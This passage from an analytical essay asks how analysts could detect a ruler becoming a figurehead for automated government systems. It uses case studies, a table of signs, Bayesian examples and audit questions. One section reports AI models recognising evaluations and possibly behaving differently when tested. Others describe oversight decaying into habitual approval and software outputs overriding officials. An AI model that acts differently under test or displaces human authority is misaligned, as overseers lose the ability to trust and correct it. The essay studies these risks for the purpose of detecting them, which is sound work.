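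The point about divergence is strong, since nothing in the argument ensures that every regime will end up in the same place. Resistance seems a weaker safeguard here. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI surveillance to make it much harder. People who see a familiar ruler signing decrees also may not know there is anything to resist, whereas the machine-breakers could see the looms that threatened their wages.

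### What governments do now

No ruler is known to have become a figurehead for software. The United Arab Emirates has gone unusually far in bringing AI into its cabinet. In June 2025 its government announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and in September 2026 it launched a Cabinet AI Adviser. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes the adviser as a way to make decisions faster, more accurate and more efficient. Later that month, *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (The National, 2026) reported that AI tools had "shaped discussion" of public programmes at a meeting where the crown prince approved, among other things, a nurseries project. In November the cabinet unveiled FedAI, a platform meant to build the "fastest, most efficient government" (The National, *UAE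 unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026).

An adviser has no formal authority, and ministers don't lose theirs by following good advice. The emphasis on speed warrants some caution, because faster decisions leave less time to examine each one. But speed is not evidence that the ministers couldn't get their way if they disagreed.

In September 2025 Albania gave software a title instead, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister that would make public contracts free of corruption. The official decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it, so he kept the formal authority. That December, prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whatever the courts decide, the case shows why analysts should examine the people who run such a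 system.

The clearest examples of software prevailing over officials come from much lower in government. Niu describes how the Dutch tax authority used a program to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, treating dual nationality as one sign of risk. Case officers could in theory review each file, but families could hardly ever get the label removed. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called the result an unprecedented injustice. Politicians had chosen the harsh repayment rules, however, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government still decided whether to keep using the program, even though it greatly affected what happened to individual families.

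## Signs that automated systems, and not the ruler, decide

Kremlinologists studied people, so many of the signs they looked for would be missing if software made the decisions. A program doesn't appear on the reviewing stand, so the line-up would look the same before and after the change. It has no birthplace or former superior from which an analyst could infer a patron. Soviet politicians hinted in *Pravda* because they needed officials' support and could not ask for it openly, but software that already drafts the decrees and makes the payments can operate without that support.

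Official wording would also become weaker evidence. One program could write all the ruler's speeches in the same style for years, whatever was happening to him, and trait scores would then describe the program's output. An upgrade might change hundreds of habitual phrases at once, and a reader trained in Rush's methods could mistake the changes for signs of a power struggle.

Officials' careers are still somewhat useful as evidence, because people buy, configure and maintain the systems. An analyst can find out who runs the government's computing centre and who promoted that person. This helps to detect whether operators have captured the system, but not whether the software's decisions override everyone, including the operators.

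*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's outputs, although the machine does not hold authority as a person in a post does. The analyst therefore has to study procedures. If a ministry pays whatever a program calculates unless someone objects within an hour, the program has much more influence than if a minister had to approve each payment.

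Formal safeguards are a poor guide to how such procedures work in practice. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that enable authoritarian practices and found over-reliance on automation and gaps in oversight under every type of regime. Some safeguards were only symbolic. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a better standard by requiring that a person be able to override a high-risk system, not merely be present (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026).

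### Six candidate signs

The table rates six signs by how well they would distinguish a figurehead from a ruler whom the systems serve faithfully. The signs about unexecuted orders, reversals and illness are new extensions of older methods. The other three come from published work on overseeing AI, most of which is not about rulers. The ratings are judgments that nobody can test yet, because there are no known cases.

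| Sign | Who could see it | Innocent explanation | Worth | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler announces orders and nobody carries them out | Outsiders, if the order should have a visible result | Lack of money, obstructive officials, or an order meant only for show | High if it keeps happening | New; extends Dahl's test |
| The ruler departs from the systems' advice and soon reverses himself | Mostly insiders, who know the advice | He saw bad results and changed his mind | Moderate | New; extends the study of policy reversals |
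| Decisions come faster than anyone could read the papers | Insiders with access to time stamps | Aides read the papers, or he settled the principle earlier | Low | Published |
| Policy stays the same while the ruler is gravely ill | Outsiders, if they know when he was ill | Ministers follow his standing instructions | Low, or moderate if new questions come up | New; extends medical intelligence |
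| No staff remain who can work without the systems | Insiders, and outsiders who follow vacancies and training | The government wanted to save money | Low by itself | Published |
| The ruler complains publicly about a system, and it stays in use | Outsiders | No replacement exists, or he was shifting blame | Moderate | Published |

Automation might make it easier to see when a ruler's orders aren't carried out. If he announces that the monthly fuel ration will rise from 40 litres to 50, and an app issues the ration, every driver can check the figure the next morning, and foreigners can ask them. One failed order proves little, and the ruler's response matters more. When North Korea's Politburo accused Jang Song Thaek of disobeying an order, Kim Jong Un had him shot. A series of failed orders is suspicious if the ruler neither gets his way nor punishes anyone. An absence of failed orders is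 weaker evidence that he is in charge, because software that drafts his announcements could leave out anything it was not going to carry out.

To interpret a ruler's reversals, analysts need to compare decisions that went against the systems' advice with decisions that followed it. Suppose he goes against the advice 20 times in a year and reverses 12 of those decisions (60%) within a month, but reverses only 5% of the decisions that followed the advice. That large difference could mean that the systems have the final say, but it would also appear if their advice were good, because he would then mostly be wrong when he disagreed. The reversals would be more suspicious if he made them before any results could have come in, or if the policies he dropped were working.

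The time a ruler takes to sign a decree is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A 60-page decree of 24,000 words takes more than an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. If the ruler signs it four minutes after it arrives, he has not read it, but busy rulers have always signed papers they had not read. A slow signature doesn't prove that he read it carefully either. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the median delay grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. The code probably waited longer in a queue and then got less attention.

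Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had fallen into a habit of approving. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would make less checking reasonable, and the study did not measure code quality directly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people supervise AI agents and found that no single behaviour consistently marked good or bad oversight. Some participants kept typing instructions and approving actions without thinking about the content. Footage of a ruler busy at a screen would therefore be weak evidence that he was in charge.

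A ruler's illness provides a natural experiment, but the result is seldom clear. If policy continues unchanged while he is unconscious, he is not making the daily decisions. An automated system could be making them, but so could competent ministers, as in Portugal after Salazar's stroke. Continuity is more suggestive of automation if the government also settles an unforeseen question, such as a bank failure or a border clash, at the usual speed although no minister had the authority to do so. Even then, the ruler might take back control when he recovers.

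The loss of trained staff and the failure to replace a system both bear on how much a government would lose by refusing to use automated systems, which *Superintelligence Strategy* describes. A ruler may keep a system he dislikes simply to avoid that loss. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose a useful test for armed forces, asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. A government could run a similar test by having one ministry work without its usual system for a week. If the ministry copes and the ruler still cannot get the system replaced, fear of disruption no longer explains why it remains.

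### What two of the signs are worth in numbers

In an invented example, an analyst puts the chance that a ruler has become a figurehead for software at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. For now, the analyst considers only one other possibility, that the software serves the ruler faithfully.

| Evidence | Probability if figurehead | Probability if faithful service | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a figurehead afterwards |
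|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate near zero | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | About 11% |
| Repeated orders that nobody carries out | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | About 57% |
| A thorough search finds no such orders | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.42 | About 4% |

The override rate, the most obvious measure, is almost worthless here because rulers who make the decisions and rulers who leave them to automated systems both seldom reject anything. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high correction rate is not necessarily desirable either, and recommends also checking the reasons for rejections and how long reviewers spend.

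The 57% figure assumes only two possible explanations. Repeated failed orders are good evidence that someone or something is disobeying the ruler, but weak evidence of whether it is software or officials. An analyst might instead start with three explanations: a 10% chance that software prevails over the ruler, a 20% chance that human officials obstruct him, and a 70% chance of faithful service. If obstruction by officials also has a 0.6 probability of producing repeated failed orders, the same evidence raises the chance that software prevails to only 28%, and obstruction by officials becomes the most likely explanation, at 56%.

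An analyst could compare offices to tell whether disobedient officials or automated systems are blocking the ruler's orders. If the orders fail in the automated pension service but succeed in a roads department that still works on paper, general disobedience among officials becomes a less likely explanation. The cause could still be the software or the people who configure it.

Planting bad proposals is also a better way to measure approval than counting rejections. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents in banks, recommends mixing seriously wrong proposals with real ones and blocking them before they can do harm. If the reviewer approves them, the agent has more autonomy in practice than under the bank's policy. A ruler's private office could do the same with draft decrees. A ruler who signed the false drafts would be inattentive, but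 not necessarily powerless.

### When the ruler's own wishes have changed

Most of these signs appear only when the ruler's wishes conflict with the systems' output. If years of one-sided briefings have changed what he wants, his orders will succeed, he will have no reason to reverse himself, and he will praise the software.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that ordinary offices make people record their own judgment before they see an automated system's recommendation. The same practice could test how much a ruler relies on such systems. Suppose he does this for 100 decisions, and his first choice matches the systems' recommendation 60 times but his final choice matches it 95 times. The advice has changed the outcome in about 35 cases. He might have had good reasons to change his mind, so somebody would have to examine those cases one by one. And if he had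 learned everything about the subject from the same systems, even his first choices would not be independent of them.

To tell whether automated systems have changed a ruler's mind, outsiders could only compare his recent positions with those he held before the systems arrived, or with the views of allies who get their information elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because politicians change their minds for many reasons. Khrushchev, for example, adopted several of Malenkov's positions before such systems existed.

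### When a system behaves differently under test

If a ruler suspected his automated systems, he could test them by ordering something they had advised against and seeing whether they complied. This works only if the systems behave the same way during a test as they do the rest of the time. Even a program with no aims of its own can behave differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them.

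Current AI models may detect tests without being programmed to. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, one model considered whether it was being evaluated.

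A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without recognising a test or behaving differently because of it. But in other work, AISI found that all the models it examined could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked. Two of them had made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, which was encouraging, but the institute could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew it was a test. Anthropic gives a similar warning about audits of its own models. More realistic tests may help, since four earlier models did little better than chance at telling imitation coding sessions from real ones.

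Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ruler is a figurehead whom the system would normally ignore. Suppose also that such a system recognises nine drills in ten and obeys during those, while a faithful system obeys in all of them. One successful drill lowers the chance of a figurehead only to about 9%. Ten would lower it to just under 4%, but only if the system's chance of recognising each drill were independent. If all ten shared a telltale feature, such as arriving on a quiet Sunday, they would be little more informative than one. A failed drill would be much stronger evidence, provided that no ordinary fault explained it.

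The ruler's real disagreements with the systems are therefore better evidence than drills, although he has to wait for them. When the systems are tested also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the trouble arose earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound and also applies to governments that buy finished systems from abroad.

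Many organisations now use one AI model to watch another. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw that human review of automated government might come to depend on more AI. If the same company supplied both the governing and the reviewing systems, their agreement would add little evidence.

### When people hide behind the system

All six signs could also appear if a security chief secretly controlled the software. The ruler's orders would fail, he would give way after disagreements, and the system would survive his complaints. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* notes that the staff who operate AI systems may take a disproportionate share of the blame for failures. Officials can also shift blame to the machine by presenting their own choice as the result of a calculation.

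Poland's program for sorting unemployed people into three groups was a mild case of ministry officials making decisions that seemed to come from a computer. The law said that the help people got should suit their needs, but internal ministry documents later showed that officials had set the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle group and 20% into each of the others. They later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, which they expected to affect hundreds of thousands of people. Unemployed people saw only the computer's result, and even the clerks could not see the formula.

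The clerks also had more influence than the records suggest. They rarely overruled the program, but some adjusted the answers they entered so that it would produce the group they wanted. An analyst who looked only at the override rate would have missed both the clerks' influence and the ministry's.

Analysts can judge the influence of the team that configures an automated system much as they would judge that of a private secretary who carries papers between officials, by watching what happens when someone new takes over. If decisions change but the ruler's views have not, the team probably has real authority. If decisions stay the same, the team may have little influence, or the new team may want the same things as the old one.

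### What design records could show

Design records are the documents that describe how a system works, who may change it and what it has done. They would be more useful than any of the outward signs. Wei and Shu name six powers that a state must keep over the AI in its armed forces, and each one suggests a question that the records should answer:

- **Policy:** Who decides which outputs may lead to which actions?
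- **Routing:** Who decides which system handles a task, and what takes over if it fails?
- **Version:** Who can choose, delay or undo an update?
- **Constraints:** Who sets what the system refuses to do and what it must pass to a human?
- **Audit:** Who controls the logs?
- **Action:** Who gives the final approval?

A state can keep the power of final approval and lose the other five powers. Wei and Shu argue that a person may nominally approve each action even though an outside supplier has determined the options. They were responding to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, who disagreed over limits on using Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then treated the company as a supply-chain risk. Their paper is conceptual and includes no tests, but its questions are specific enough for an auditor to use.

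Niu concentrates on what the ruler never sees. A system that prepares a briefing would keep a list of the documents it used, those it found but excluded, and those it cut for lack of space, with a short reason for each exclusion. Suppose that over a year it excluded 5% of reports from most provinces but 60% of those from one province where there had been riots. The ruler could ask why, even if he could not understand how the model worked. Such a record could also reveal that the systems had been shaping his wishes, which none of the outward signs would.

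Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system's technical access may exceed what anyone has authorised, so an auditor should compare what the rules allow with what the system can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds two tests. The system's behaviour has to respond to human reasons, and the person named as responsible has to understand the system and be able to change it. A minister who is only listed as "owner" on a form would fail the second test.

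Records also have gaps. *Who Approved This?* (2026), on code review at a financial technology start-up, describes approvals in which an agent read the code and a person checked its findings and made the decision. The platform recorded only that someone had approved. The paper draws on answers from only two reviewers, but the problem is probably common, because most systems record what a person clicked, not what they considered. Whoever controls the logs can also alter them, so copies should go to someone independent of the operators.

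Foreign analysts will rarely see such logs, but they may find purchase contracts, user manuals and job advertisements. Warning signs would include a contract that lets the supplier change the model without notice, or a ministry that no longer hires anyone able to do the work by hand. Poland's formula became available partly because a court ruled that it was public information. In a closed regime, analysts would probably have to rely on a defector from the computing centre, or wait until the regime fell and somebody opened its files.
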